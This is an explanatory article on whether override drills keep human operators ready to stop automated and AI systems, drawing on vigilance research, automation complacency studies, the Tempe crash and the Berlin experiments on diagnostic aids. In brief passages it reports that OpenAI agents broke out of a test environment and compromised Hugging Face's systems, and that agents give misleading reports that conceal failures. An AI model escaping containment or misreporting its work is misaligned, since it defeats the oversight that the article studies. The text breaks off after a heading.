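# Override drills for AI systems: does practice keep human operators ready to intervene?

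## What is an override drill, and why would anyone practise stopping an AI?

An override drill is a planned exercise in which the people who supervise an automated or AI system practise detecting that it has gone wrong, deciding to intervene, taking control or stopping it, and carrying on safely without it. An override is any human act that stops, reverses or replaces what the system is doing. The operator is the person who supervises the system and has the authority to intervene. Pilots and nuclear control-room crews were rehearsing for equipment failures long before plants were run by machine learning. Almost nobody has evaluated such drills for the operators of AI systems, so most of the evidence comes from aviation, process control, nuclear power, air defence, medicine and office security.

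In January 2022, an AI controller began running a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant belonging to JSR, a materials company. The column separates two substances with similar boiling points, and rain or snow can upset it by suddenly changing the air temperature. Conventional automatic control could not handle these disturbances, so experienced operators had previously set the valves by hand. Yokogawa (2022), the automation firm that supplied the controller, reported that the AI ran the column for 35 consecutive days and that "only monitoring was needed". The plant kept its existing safety interlocks, and the companies planned beforehand how staff would respond if the AI malfunctioned.

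The trial then ran for most of a year. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant, by then part of ENEOS Materials, would officially adopt the controller, and that operators no longer had to make manual inputs. In the same announcement, a director at ENEOS Materials called the retirement of experienced staff one of the industry's severe challenges. By 2025, several AI agents of the same type were controlling gas treatment at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia, where Yokogawa (2025) listed "a significant decrease in operator manual intervention" among the early results. These accounts come from the vendor and are probably favourable, but there is little reason to doubt that operators now adjust the valves less often.

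Yokogawa reported no problems during the trial year. But suppose that a few years later the controller begins to open and close a valve too far, and the liquid level in the column starts to swing. The operator on shift has to switch the AI off and run the column by hand. She may have done that for years before 2022, or she may have joined in 2024 and never done it.

### Pressing the button is the fourth step

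Her override has five steps:

1. She notices that something is wrong, because the level is swinging more than the weather would explain.
2. She diagnoses it. A faulty sensor, a sticking valve and a misbehaving controller can look much alike on a screen, and they call for different responses.
3. She decides to intervene, knowing that she may have to answer for lost product if the AI was right after all.
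4. She acts, and switches the controller off.
5. She continues without it, holding the column steady by hand for as long as the repair takes.

Action also comes fourth in a scheme from nuclear power. *Cognitive Basis for Human Reliability Analysis* (Whaley, Xing and colleagues, 2016), a review of research on human cognition for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sorts the work of plant operators into detecting, understanding, decision-making, action and teamwork, though a crew needs teamwork throughout. For AI systems, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same sequence: monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene. It draws the sequence as a loop because an intervention changes the system, and the overseer then has to monitor the effects. It also lists what a person needs before intervening, including the authority, the skill, the willingness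 to take responsibility and a correct picture of the situation. That picture matters just as much for the fifth step, because nobody can safely take over a process without knowing its state.

Legal texts on stopping AI tend to focus on the stop button. The EU AI Act, for instance, refers to interrupting a high-risk system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that stopping is an institutional practice rather than a device, and begins with about the simplest example possible. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and the steps caught his clothing. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. The riders were untrained bystanders with no assigned duty, so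 the case is weak evidence about professional operators. Still, the hazard was plain, anyone present was allowed to press the button, and the stop came far too late.

The Act requires more than a stop button. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can understand its limits, stay alert to over-reliance, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign competent, trained staff with enough authority. The same paper points out that an outsider can observe that a firm assigned somebody and gave some training, but neither fact is good evidence that the person could do the job in a real incident. Watching that person attempt it in a drill would be better evidence.

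Practice cannot, however, give operators a means of stopping a system if they lack one. Perez used two language models to classify some 1,400 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 he retained. Where a stop was possible but nobody made one, either the legal authority or the technical capacity was missing. For physical harms and for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps on their own), it was mostly the technical capacity. The only benefit of rehearsal for an operator in that position is that it may reveal the gap before an accident does.

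### The kinds of exercise

Organisations can practise an override in several ways, and most of them leave out some of the five steps.

| Exercise | What happens | Steps it practises | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop discussion | Staff talk through an invented failure | Diagnose, decide | Noticing, and all hands-on work |
| Simulator session | Operators meet a simulated fault on a copy of their controls | All five, if the fault comes unannounced | Faults that nobody thought to simulate |
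| Live shutdown | Staff stop the real system at an agreed time | Act, then continue while the system stays off | Noticing and diagnosing, since nothing is wrong |
| AI-off session | Staff do the work without the AI for a set period | Continue | The four steps that lead up to it |
| Seeded errors | Someone plants a deliberate fault in the system's output | Notice, diagnose, decide | Usually, continuing without the system |

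What a drill exercises depends heavily on what the participants know beforehand. In a scripted drill, they know or can guess the event, its timing and the correct response, so even the most realistic simulator session gives them no practice at noticing the problem and little at diagnosing it. For example, an operator whose timetable lists "controller failure" for that day's session already knows what will go wrong.

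Two variants are specific to AI. In a stand-down drill, someone orders an AI agent to stop, and staff check that all its activity and access have ended. Nobody can take that for granted after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and compromised the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. A reliance drill tests whether users reject errors deliberately planted in an AI's advice.

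### Bainbridge's argument

The case for drills goes back to *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on process plants by the psychologist Bainbridge (1983). Bainbridge examined the jobs that designers leave to people once they have automated everything they can. The operator has to watch the automatic system and, when it fails, take over or call someone who can. Bainbridge argued that taking over depends on abilities people get from running the process themselves.

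One of these is manual skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly in very few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing above and below the target. That skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has only monitored the process for some years may control it like a beginner again. If the level swings after she takes over, she cannot easily tell whether the plant is still faulty or she misjudged her last adjustment.

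Operators' knowledge of the process also fades without use. People build it by trying things and seeing what happens, and they best recall what they use often. Classroom teaching without practical exercises mostly doesn't stick. Operators also need a sense of what the plant is doing at the moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over quickly from a failed controller doesn't have that time. The controller may also have been compensating for the fault, hiding the trend until it was too late to correct. And because something has already gone wrong, the operator needs more skill than usual.

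An organisation may not notice the loss of manual skills for a while. Bainbridge saw that the first people to supervise an automated plant are often its former manual operators, who still have their old skills, but that later generations will not have them. At JSR, veteran operators judged the AI's control instructions before it controlled the real column, but their successors may learn the job on a column the AI already runs.

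Operators used to get practice by doing the work. Automation takes that practice away but leaves them responsible on the days when they need it most, so someone has to provide it deliberately. Bainbridge suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short period in each shift or, if managers found that idea laughable, practise on a simulator. A crude simulator can teach how a process basically behaves, but operators need a faithful one to develop fast and accurate reactions. Her last irony is that the most successful automation, which hardly ever needs a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

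Bainbridge thought practice had limits. Where stopping is simple and cheap, she would have the machine shut itself down, and where a failure unfolds in seconds, only an automatic response is quick enough. Drills therefore matter most when people must keep a system stable by hand, such as an aircraft in flight, and have some time to think. No simulator can present a fault that nobody has imagined, so she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than fixed responses. She thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence. She also warned against making the computer fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

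Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* presents an argument with some supporting studies, but it does not test a drill. More than thirty years later, in a 2017 tribute with the same title, Strauch judged that the problems it raised were still unresolved. He also linked one aviation accident to a lack of the occasional manual control that Bainbridge had recommended. His paper supports her diagnosis but does not establish whether her remedy works.

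The diagnosis applies almost unchanged to the AI on the distillation column, since the operator's job there is the one Bainbridge described. It fits AI agents that write code or handle files less closely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the same irony applies, and that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. But they describe two problems that a 1983 control room did not have in the same form. First, agents produce more intermediate steps than anyone can review, faster than anyone can match, and users approve one request after another until they stop reading closely. Second, people who learn a task with an agent's help may never acquire the skill, in which case an AI-off session would be teaching it for the first time. They recommend regular unaided work, rotation between tasks, and planted errors, with a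 break or retraining for operators who miss one. Their paper is a position paper, so these are recommendations and not yet results.

### A proposal: 72 hours without AI

One recent proposal turns Bainbridge's remedy into a pass-or-fail test. An institution would have to prove that it can run for 72 hours without AI, under stress and within agreed limits on error. The proposal uses a petrochemical unit as its worked example.

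The plant first writes down its triggers, the conditions for taking control away from the AI. Some concern the AI itself, such as corrupted sensor data or control actions that make the process oscillate. Others concern safety, such as a pressure close to the level that would trip the emergency system. A third group relies on human judgment, such as when the AI's recommendations conflict with what operators can see for themselves or when security staff suspect tampering. If any trigger occurs, staff immediately switch the AI off or limit it to giving advice.

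Console operators have the authority to declare an AI emergency without waiting for a distant AI team. The shift supervisor decides how long the AI stays off and when to escalate to an emergency shutdown. Security staff investigate, but they cannot veto an urgent safety decision. The plant also sets a target time for reaching safe manual control, such as 30 minutes for the unit to be demonstrably stable without AI, and measures itself against that target in simulations or controlled drills. When the AI is turned back on, it only gives advice at first, while people keep running the unit and compare its choices with their own.

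A hypothetical tabletop exercise illustrates the idea. After three good years, the AI running a high-pressure column begins to push the unit too hard, and the operations team switches it off. The participants expect to stabilise the column in 15 to 30 minutes. It takes considerably longer, alarms pile up without the AI to sort them, and a junior operator realises that her only experience of running the column without the AI comes from training slides. No plant held this exercise, so the overrun is only what the proposal predicts, not evidence that it would happen. There are also no sector-wide studies yet of how much manual skill petrochemical operators have lost to AI.

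The 72 hours address the danger of losing the fifth step. A unit whose staff failed the test could still halt safely, because a plant's emergency shutdown system trips on physical conditions such as pressure or gas and does not depend on the AI. Losing the fifth step would be far more serious for a hospital or a power grid, where halting is itself a disaster, than for a column that can stand idle.

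### What practice has to overcome

Researchers have named the main ways a capable person can fail to override an automated system. Automation complacency is checking the system less than its possible failures warrant, as when an operator glances at the column once a shift because it has run without trouble for a year. Automation bias is either missing a problem because the aid did not flag it (an omission error) or following the aid's wrong advice (a commission error). The vigilance decrement is the tendency to detect fewer rare signals the longer one watches for them. Bainbridge estimated that even highly motivated people can watch effectively for only about half an hour. Skill decay is the loss of a trained ability through lack of use.

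Practice at the controls is an obvious way to counter skill decay. It is much less clear that practice corrects misplaced trust in the AI or helps tired operators stay alert, and people disagree about whether override drills can help with these problems.

The hopeful view is that drills keep judgment sharp. Operators who have met failures in practice remember that the system can fail, check it more, and know what to do when it does. The sceptical view is that drills only teach a routine. Staff learn the scenario, managers record attendance, and both become more confident than their ability warrants. The two views disagree about transfer, the extent to which people correctly use what they learned in practice in a different, real situation. On the hopeful view, operators who have rehearsed a sticking valve should also do better when a sensor feeds the controller false readings. Sceptics would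 expect them to handle the valve quickly but feel ready for the sensor failure without being any better at handling it.

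## Why do people who supervise reliable automation miss its failures?

An operator supervising an AI that runs a distillation column can't override it if she doesn't notice that the liquid level is swinging. She may have watched the screen for two hours and become worse at spotting trouble, which is called the vigilance decrement. Or she may hardly be watching, because the AI has run the column well for a year and she has other work to do, which is called automation complacency. People often confuse the two because the operator misses the fault either way, but rest only helps with the vigilance decrement.

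### Watching for something rare

Research on vigilance began with British radar operators in the Second World War, who searched the Bay of Biscay from the air for German submarines. They had extensive training and strong reasons to concentrate, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he published his first experiments in 1948. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the main task, in which a pointer moved around a blank dial one step per second and skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes. Participants had to report the skips, which made up about one percent of the movements.

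In Mackworth's experiment, detection fell after the first half hour and stayed low for the rest of a two-hour session, even though the task was very simple. The initial fall was about 10 percent, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council volume on tank crews. Later studies mostly found that the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes. Bainbridge's estimate that people can watch effectively for about half an hour comes from Mackworth's work.

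A half-hour break restored performance completely. In one condition, participants received a telephone message after an hour telling them to try harder, and their detection rose sharply. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) attribute this to the interruption rather than the encouragement, because urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Mackworth also told some participants that an aircraft would enter a danger zone after an hour and that they should expect more signals then. This made no difference either, so warning operators that the next hour is risky probably won't keep them alert.

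### Does watching exhaust attention or fail to hold it?

Psychologists still disagree about what causes the decline. One theory is that watching is hard work that uses up a limited supply of attention, which only rest can restore. Another is that the supply stays the same, but people gradually give more of it to daydreams and other concerns because the task is so unrewarding. There is evidence for both. *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands*, a brain-stimulation study, cites experiments in which extra demands made the decline steeper, as the first theory predicts. It also cites a finding that people who report performing mindlessly do worse when targets are rare, which seems to fit the second theory better.

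One way to test the two accounts is to give people feedback on their performance. Feedback might make them try harder from the start, but it gives them no rest, so if watching exhausts attention, their performance should still decline just as fast. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) had 595 students watch for a zero among Ds and backward Ds, each shown for a fraction of a second. The task lasted nine minutes, with a ten-second pause between its five blocks. During each pause, about half of the students saw their accuracy in the block they had just finished, while the others saw only a countdown.

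The students' ability to tell zeros from Ds declined steadily without feedback but barely declined with it. Both groups had the same pauses, so exhaustion cannot easily explain the difference. But the task was short, and one character in six was a target. A control-room shift lasts for hours and may contain no faults, so fatigue could matter much more there. It is also unclear what feedback an employer could give after a shift without faults, since there would be no detections to score.

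### Noticing is partly a decision

Real faults are seldom as clear as a zero. The level in the column also moves a little during normal operation, so the operator has to decide how much movement indicates a fault. Signal detection theory separates her sensitivity (d′), which is how well she can tell a fault from normal operation, from her criterion, which is how much evidence she requires before she reports one.

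Suppose that each look at the screen gives her a score for how bad things seem. In normal operation the scores average 0, during a fault they average 2, and in both cases they vary around the average with a standard deviation of 1. Her d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, which is 2. Her criterion is the score above which she calls a fault. Researchers cannot see these scores, so they work backwards from her hit rate (the share of faults she reports) and her false-alarm rate (the share of normal looks she reports as faults):

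- d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. The second quantity, c, is zero when her cutoff lies midway between the averages and rises as she becomes more reluctant to report a fault.

Now suppose she looks 10,000 times, and a fault is present 100 of those times. The table compares a cutoff midway between the averages with a much stricter one.

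| Cutoff | Faults caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 9,900 | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (c = 0) | 84 | 1,571 | 1,587 |
| 3.3 (c = 2.3) | 10 | 5 | 95 |

Her sensitivity is the same in both rows. With the strict cutoff she misses 90 faults out of 100, but she makes far fewer mistakes overall, because the plant is healthy nearly every time she looks. If she only wants to be right as often as possible, 3.3 is about the best cutoff. So when faults are rare, someone who learns from experience will drift towards assuming that all is well.

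The best cutoff also depends on how bad each mistake is. If missing a fault is 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the midway cutoff is best again. But an operator who has to justify every needless shutdown, and has never seen a missed fault do damage, has little reason to lower her cutoff that far.

Experiments support the basic prediction. In a 1969 experiment that Klein and Feltmate discuss, participants looked at rows of six discs and reported when one disc was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disc varied between 2 and 36 percent. As it rose, participants made both more correct reports and more false alarms, which is what a looser criterion would produce. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when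 only one image in a hundred did.

Professionals show the effect as well. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) had radiologists read a set of mammograms both mixed into their ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare, and in a session where half the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in ordinary work and 12 percent when half the cases had cancer. An operator checking a plant or an agent's log faces the same imbalance between many normal cases and a few bad ones, though the task isn't quite like searching an image.

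Some of the vigilance decrement may also be a shift in criterion. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that in many studies sensitivity stayed constant over the watch while people became more reluctant to report a signal, perhaps because they were learning how rare signals were. According to the paper, sensitivity truly falls only in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or a fast stream of events. Researchers have argued about this since 1963, when two studies reached opposite conclusions. Robison and colleagues did find a loss of sensitivity in students who had to judge a briefly flashed character every second.

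In principle, counting false alarms can separate the two explanations. A stricter criterion reduces false alarms along with hits, whereas a loss of sensitivity with a neutral criterion increases false alarms. But Klein and Feltmate point out that someone who looks away or thinks of something else for part of the watch reports nothing during that time, true or false. In the data, this is hard to tell from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity, even though the person may be able to see a fault and willing to report it while paying attention.

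### How steady automation loses its supervisor's attention

Most of Mackworth's participants had nothing to do but watch, whereas complacency shows up when the operator has other work. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 40 people a simple flight simulation with three tasks. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the gauges, and they were supposed to catch any malfunction the system missed.

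*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report from the same laboratory, describes an experiment of this design in detail. The 24 adult participants first practised all three tasks by hand for ten minutes. The experimenters told them to concentrate on steering and fuel, but warned them that the automation was not completely reliable. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. For half of the participants reliability stayed constant, with the automation catching 14 of the 16 malfunctions for some and 9 for the others. For the other half it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. An uncaught malfunction corrected itself after ten seconds.

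In the first ten minutes the two groups did about equally well. After that, people whose automation changed in reliability caught more of the failures in every block, and over 80 percent from the fifth block on. Detection stayed low among people whose automation had constant reliability, averaging roughly a third of failures. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still did not catch up.

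The researchers attribute the missed failures to people forming an early opinion of an automated system and not revising it if nothing changes. Competition for attention also matters. Parasuraman and colleagues found that when monitoring the gauges was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability changed. This suggests that participants could see the failures but weren't looking at the gauges when they had two other tasks to do.

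These participants had only brief practice, and the automation missed between 12.5 and 44 percent of malfunctions, a rate no plant would accept. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, came closer to real work by having the automation fail only once in a half-hour session. Fewer of the participants who had other tasks caught the failure when it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. Time on watch and competing work are separate causes of missed failures, but they can evidently combine.

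Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They attribute complacency to people shifting their attention from the automated task to manual tasks that compete for it. They also found automation bias in both experts and beginners, and in teams as well as individuals, and judged that neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

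Evidence from aviation fits their account. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes an analysis of 143 reported flying incidents in which people had lost track of the situation. The main problem was that they failed to monitor, and the most frequent reason was distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was a separate, less common reason. But pilots do sometimes trust automation too much. In an experiment Gawron also describes, one third of the pilots kept using an automated aid the whole time it was failing.

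### When is it reasonable not to look?

NASA's scheme for classifying aviation incidents defines complacency partly by an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, objected that researchers had called operators complacent without working out how much checking was justified. An operator with several things to watch cannot watch them all constantly. She should look less often at whatever seldom fails, but she will then occasionally miss a fault, so a missed fault does not prove complacency. Researchers should compare how often she checks the system with how often an ideal operator would.

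In a simple model, every check takes the operator the same small amount of time, and an unnoticed fault does steady damage until the next check. The interval between checks that minimises the total loss from checking time and damage is proportional to the square root of the average time between faults. If a new controller fails a hundred times less often than the old one, she should therefore check it a tenth as often, though an observer might well call that complacent.

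The objection weakens the evidence from the flight simulation but doesn't remove it. To catch every failure, participants would have had to check all four gauges at least every ten seconds while steering and pumping fuel, so even an ideal operator might have missed some. But an ideal operator would check more often when the automation misses seven malfunctions in ten minutes than when it misses two, and the constant-reliability participants did about equally badly in both cases. With only six people at each reliability level, a real difference could have gone undetected, but the results give no sign that these participants adjusted their checking to the risk.

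### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car with an automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber relied on an operator behind the wheel to take over if the system failed and to intervene in emergencies like this one. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path.

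The operator was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the impact. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. A vigilance decrement can develop in that time, but it is a poor explanation here, because the operator was looking away from the road rather than watching it and failing to see the woman. Moray and Inagaki's argument does not excuse the operator either. On a city street a hazard can appear and kill someone within seconds, so an ideal operator would have to watch the road almost continuously, however well the earlier trips had gone.

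The investigators named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause. They listed Uber's lack of adequate measures against automation complacency as one of the contributing factors. The company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It could check on operators through video from inside the cars but rarely did.

### Approving what an AI agent does

A coding agent usually asks its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. In March 2026, when the AI company Anthropic introduced an automatic approval mode for its coding agent Claude Code, it reported that users approved 93 percent of these requests. This approval rate doesn't show whether users were rubber-stamping, because if 93 percent of the requests were sensible, a user who read every one carefully would approve the same share. To calculate a hit rate, we would need to know which requests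 were harmful and how many of those the users refused.

A clearer measure is how often people stop reviewing individual actions. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (February 2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and very experienced users in more than 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic thinks they switch from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That could be the kind of sensible reduction in monitoring that Moray and Inagaki had in mind. But interruption counts leave out the problems users missed, and Anthropic is reporting on its own product.

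In a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, cited by Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and will often work, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests don't cover the error. Agents can also give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that conceal failures. In signal detection terms, such a report lowers the user's sensitivity, however alert she is, because it makes a bad run look more like a good one.

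### Which of these failures could a drill reach?

Breaks and shorter watches address the vigilance decrement more directly than drills, which cannot lengthen an operator's attention span. Practice may improve her initial performance without preventing the decline. Robison and colleagues describe soldiers who trained to detect improvised bombs. On a later test without feedback, those who had received feedback in training did better than those who had not, but their detection still fell as the watch went on. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes one experiment in which performance stayed stable after several hundred practice trials had made detection automatic. That might work for an alarm pattern that always looks the same, but a misbehaving AI may look different every time.

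The criterion seems easier to change. In a drill, managers can show that they accept a needless stop, and operators can see the consequences of a missed fault. There is also laboratory evidence that people who train with frequent signals later detect more of them, even when signals are rare. But one or two drills a year hardly change how often an operator encounters a fault, and what she sees between drills will tend to raise her criterion again.

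Complacency is harder to reduce with drills. Parasuraman and Manzey say that simple practice does not overcome it, but this need not apply to a drill in which the automation actually fails. In the flight simulation, changing the automation's reliability did keep people checking it. Practice at taking control, however, does not ensure that operators pay attention. The operator in Tempe could have rehearsed emergency braking every week and still been looking at her phone. A second person in the car, or a supervisor who regularly reviewed the video, would have been more likely to get her to watch the road.

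## Does experiencing failures in training make operators check more?

Psychologists in Berlin tested whether it matters if operators watch an AI fail in training or only read in a manual that it sometimes fails. Like the distillation column, their simulated process ran automatically nearly all the time, a computer aid dealt with faults, and a person had to step in when the aid got something wrong.

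Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 24 engineering students supervise the life-support system of an imaginary spacecraft. Now and then a valve leaked or a sensor broke, and a diagnostic aid raised an alarm, named the fault and listed the steps for handling it. The student carried out the steps and ordered a repair, which took a minute and worked only if the diagnosis was right.

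Students could check the aid against the tank levels, the gas flows and a graph of the last four minutes. These readings stayed hidden until the student clicked on them and disappeared after ten seconds, so the researchers could count every check. The students also had to log a reading once a minute and click on a symbol that appeared at unpredictable times.

On the first day, the students spent four hours learning to find and manage faults by hand. On the second day, they learned to use the aid, and the researchers warned all of them that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. Ten faults occurred during this training. The aid detected all ten for half of the students but missed two for the others. To make sure students noticed these misses, the researchers had them record every fault and gave them feedback after each 20-minute unit.

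The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly but missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80 percent failed to notice that fault before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18.2 percent of those who had experienced missed alarms in training.

By then the warned-only students had seen the aid catch 19 faults in a row, ten in training and nine in the test, which gave them reason to discount the warning. The other students had seen it catch 17 of 19, and the two misses were apparently enough to keep them checking. In the quiet periods before faults, they clicked on readings about 19 times a minute, compared with 14 for the warned-only group.

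When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the groups did almost equally well, with 22.2 percent of the warned-only students and 18.2 percent of the experienced students failing to notice it. The warned-only students had apparently learned from one failure during the test what the experienced students had learned in training, but most of them had missed that first fault. In a real plant, missing it could cause an accident. This is a good argument for override drills, which let operators experience their first failure where it does no harm.

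The groups were very small. The researchers excluded one student for not following the procedure, and the percentages for the first missed alarm correspond to roughly eight out of ten people in one group and two out of eleven in the other. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size is very uncertain. The training also combined failures with feedback, so the experiment doesn't show that failures alone would have worked. An operator who overlooks a silent failure in a drill and isn't told about it afterwards may trust the system more.

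### The protection was specific

At the last fault of the test, the aid raised the alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis. As a result, 74 percent of the students ordered the wrong repair, and those who had experienced missed alarms in training did no better than the others. They hadn't checked the earlier diagnoses more carefully either. Both groups looked at about 60 percent of the readings relevant to each diagnosis.

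Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89 percent of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49 percent among those who accepted it. Experience with missed alarms had made students watch the plant more closely when the aid gave no alarm, but it had not made them doubt the aid when it reported a fault.

With 23 participants, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a modest benefit. However, the same laboratory found the reverse pattern in a 2006 experiment, summarised by Bahner and colleagues, in which the training contained false diagnoses instead of missed alarms. Participants who had experienced false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only received a warning, but they did not look at the plant any more often while the aid raised no alarm.

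Bahner, Hüper and Manzey reported a study of the same kind of training, with 24 participants, in a 2008 journal article. They concluded that exposure to failures reduced complacency but might not eliminate it. The 2006 and 2008 reports may describe the same experiment, so it is safer to count them as one piece of evidence.

Bahner and colleagues consider this specificity desirable in principle. If an aid's alarms are unreliable but its diagnoses are sound, a sensible operator checks for missed alarms and doesn't waste time checking the diagnoses. But she can only do this if she knows all of the aid's weak points, so they recommend that training include failures of every automated function.

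Experience may not always be this specific. Bahner and colleagues note that Muir and Moray (1996) found that distrust spread from one function of a system to another. Whether it spreads may depend on how separate the functions look to the user. An alarm light and a written diagnosis are easy to tell apart, so people may readily trust one and not the other.

The operator of the distillation column may therefore need separate practice with a controller that raises no alarm when the level swings and with one that names the wrong valve as the cause. If so, Bainbridge's point that no simulator can present a fault nobody has imagined is more worrying. The Berlin results give little reason to expect that a few failures would make people suspicious in general, which is how a drill programme could cover unimagined faults indirectly.

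### How long does one failure stay with people?

A drill is useful only if its effect lasts until the next real failure. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) studied this in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, with 88 engineering students and a newer version of the spacecraft task. The aid now carried out the whole repair by itself once the student confirmed its diagnosis.

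According to *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), an earlier conference paper on the same experiment, students practised for about four hours without the aid and had to pass a 45-minute test of their manual skill. The researchers then told them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always cross-check its diagnosis before confirming it.

For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. All students then saw either five or twenty correct diagnoses, followed by a final wrong one. The researchers had told everyone to expect a longer session than they got, so nobody could guess which fault would be the last. The table gives the number of students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis.

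| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (half an hour) | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 (two hours) | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both together | 9 of 44 | 2 of 44 |

Students in the two-hour groups also rated their trust in the aid every half hour. An early failure caused a sharp drop in trust, which recovered only slowly as the aid gave correct diagnoses. But the students who had seen the failure didn't start checking less as their trust recovered. Over the two hours, they looked at 97.4 percent of the readings they needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92.0 percent among students who had seen no failure. Manzey and colleagues conclude that a failure affects people's behavior for longer than it affects their stated trust in the aid.

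That conclusion is well supported for checking but less so for errors. Most of the difference in errors comes from the students who worked for only half an hour, where an early failure reduced the number misled from six to none. Among those who worked for two hours, two students who had an early failure were misled, compared with three who had not. These numbers are too small to show whether the protection lasted.

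Two hours is very short compared with the months or years that an operator may spend with a system that works. Manzey and colleagues think that engineering students are reasonably similar to the people who operate such systems, but acknowledge that they cannot say how compressing years of experience into two hours affects the results.

Recording what operators check would be a better way to evaluate a drill than asking how much they trust the system. A manager who surveyed these students after two hours would have seen their trust rising again and might have concluded that the lesson had worn off, although the students were still checking almost everything.

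In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey judged that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. These results fit the claim about instructions, since nine of the 44 students who had not experienced an automation failure earlier accepted the wrong diagnosis after the researchers had told them to check every diagnosis. The results also fit the claim about training if "prevent" means "rule out", because experiencing a failure made this error rarer but did not eliminate it.

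### Looking without seeing

Eleven of the 88 students accepted the aid's final wrong diagnosis, and the researchers stopped the simulation to ask them what they had looked at. Six had skipped some of the necessary readings. The other five had opened all of them, and those readings clearly contradicted the aid's diagnosis.

Four of those five could not correctly report what they had just seen. Three of them said the nitrogen flow had been normal, when it had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and accepted its diagnosis anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

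Manzey and colleagues had seen signs of this in an earlier experiment with 56 students, reported in the same article. Of the 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the necessary readings. The students who caught the error slowed down when a reading didn't fit, whereas those who missed it went through the readings at their usual speed. They still did the check the researchers had taught them, but they had stopped paying attention to the result.

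A drill could easily make this problem worse. If an instructor marks operators on whether they opened the right screens, they learn to open them but not necessarily to take in the readings. The instructor could test whether an operator has taken in a reading by asking her to state it and say what she would expect it to be if the AI were right. None of the Berlin experiments tried this in training, but the idea follows fairly directly from how the researchers detected the problem.

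### Taking the task back for ten minutes

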